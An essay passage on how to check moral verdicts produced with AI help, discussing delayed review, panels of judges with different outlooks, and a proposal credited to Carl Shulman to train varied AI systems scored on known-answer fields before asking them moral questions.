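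Judges can also review a verdict later. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect of AI persuasion faded within months. A judge who still agrees with a moral verdict after half a year, and after hearing the arguments again in reverse order, has a better reason to trust it than one who has just left the debate. Waiting is harder when a decision is urgent, and a later review can't correct an irreversible decision. It also won't reveal a lasting change in the judge's values, since the judge will use the new values to review the verdict.

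Using judges with different moral outlooks is another check. If a religious conservative, a utilitarian and someone with no interest in moral theory all accept a conclusion, it probably doesn't depend on an intuition that only one of them has. They should judge separately, or at least record their verdicts before talking. In the experiment by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, the three models were nearly unanimous partly because the later ones copied the earlier ones. Even judges who decide separately may share a prejudice if they are people from the same period or models trained on the same text. For most of history, a varied panel of educated people might well have approved of slavery.

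Bentham's Bulldog proposes looking for agreement among AI systems that reason in very different ways. In one version, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train many systems with different rules for forming beliefs. Some would rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, for example, and others would give more weight to simple general theories. Developers would test the systems on questions with known answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, which would give them a track record that moral advisers otherwise lack. They would then put moral questions to the most successful systems.

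Methods of reasoning that work in other fields might not work in ethics. Simplicity, for example, may be an excellent guide in physics but a poor one in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that finding the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions. An ideal utilitarian and an ideal follower of Kant might also reason equally well and never agree. Bentham's Bulldog still puts the chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%, and expects such systems to get closer to those answers than humans do even if they fall short.

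Disagreement between varied judges is also informative. If they reach different verdicts on the two populations after hearing the same facts and accepting the same logic, the answer depends on an intuition that not all reasonable people share. That may be a good reason for a decision maker to choose policies acceptable on both views, or to put off irreversible choices.
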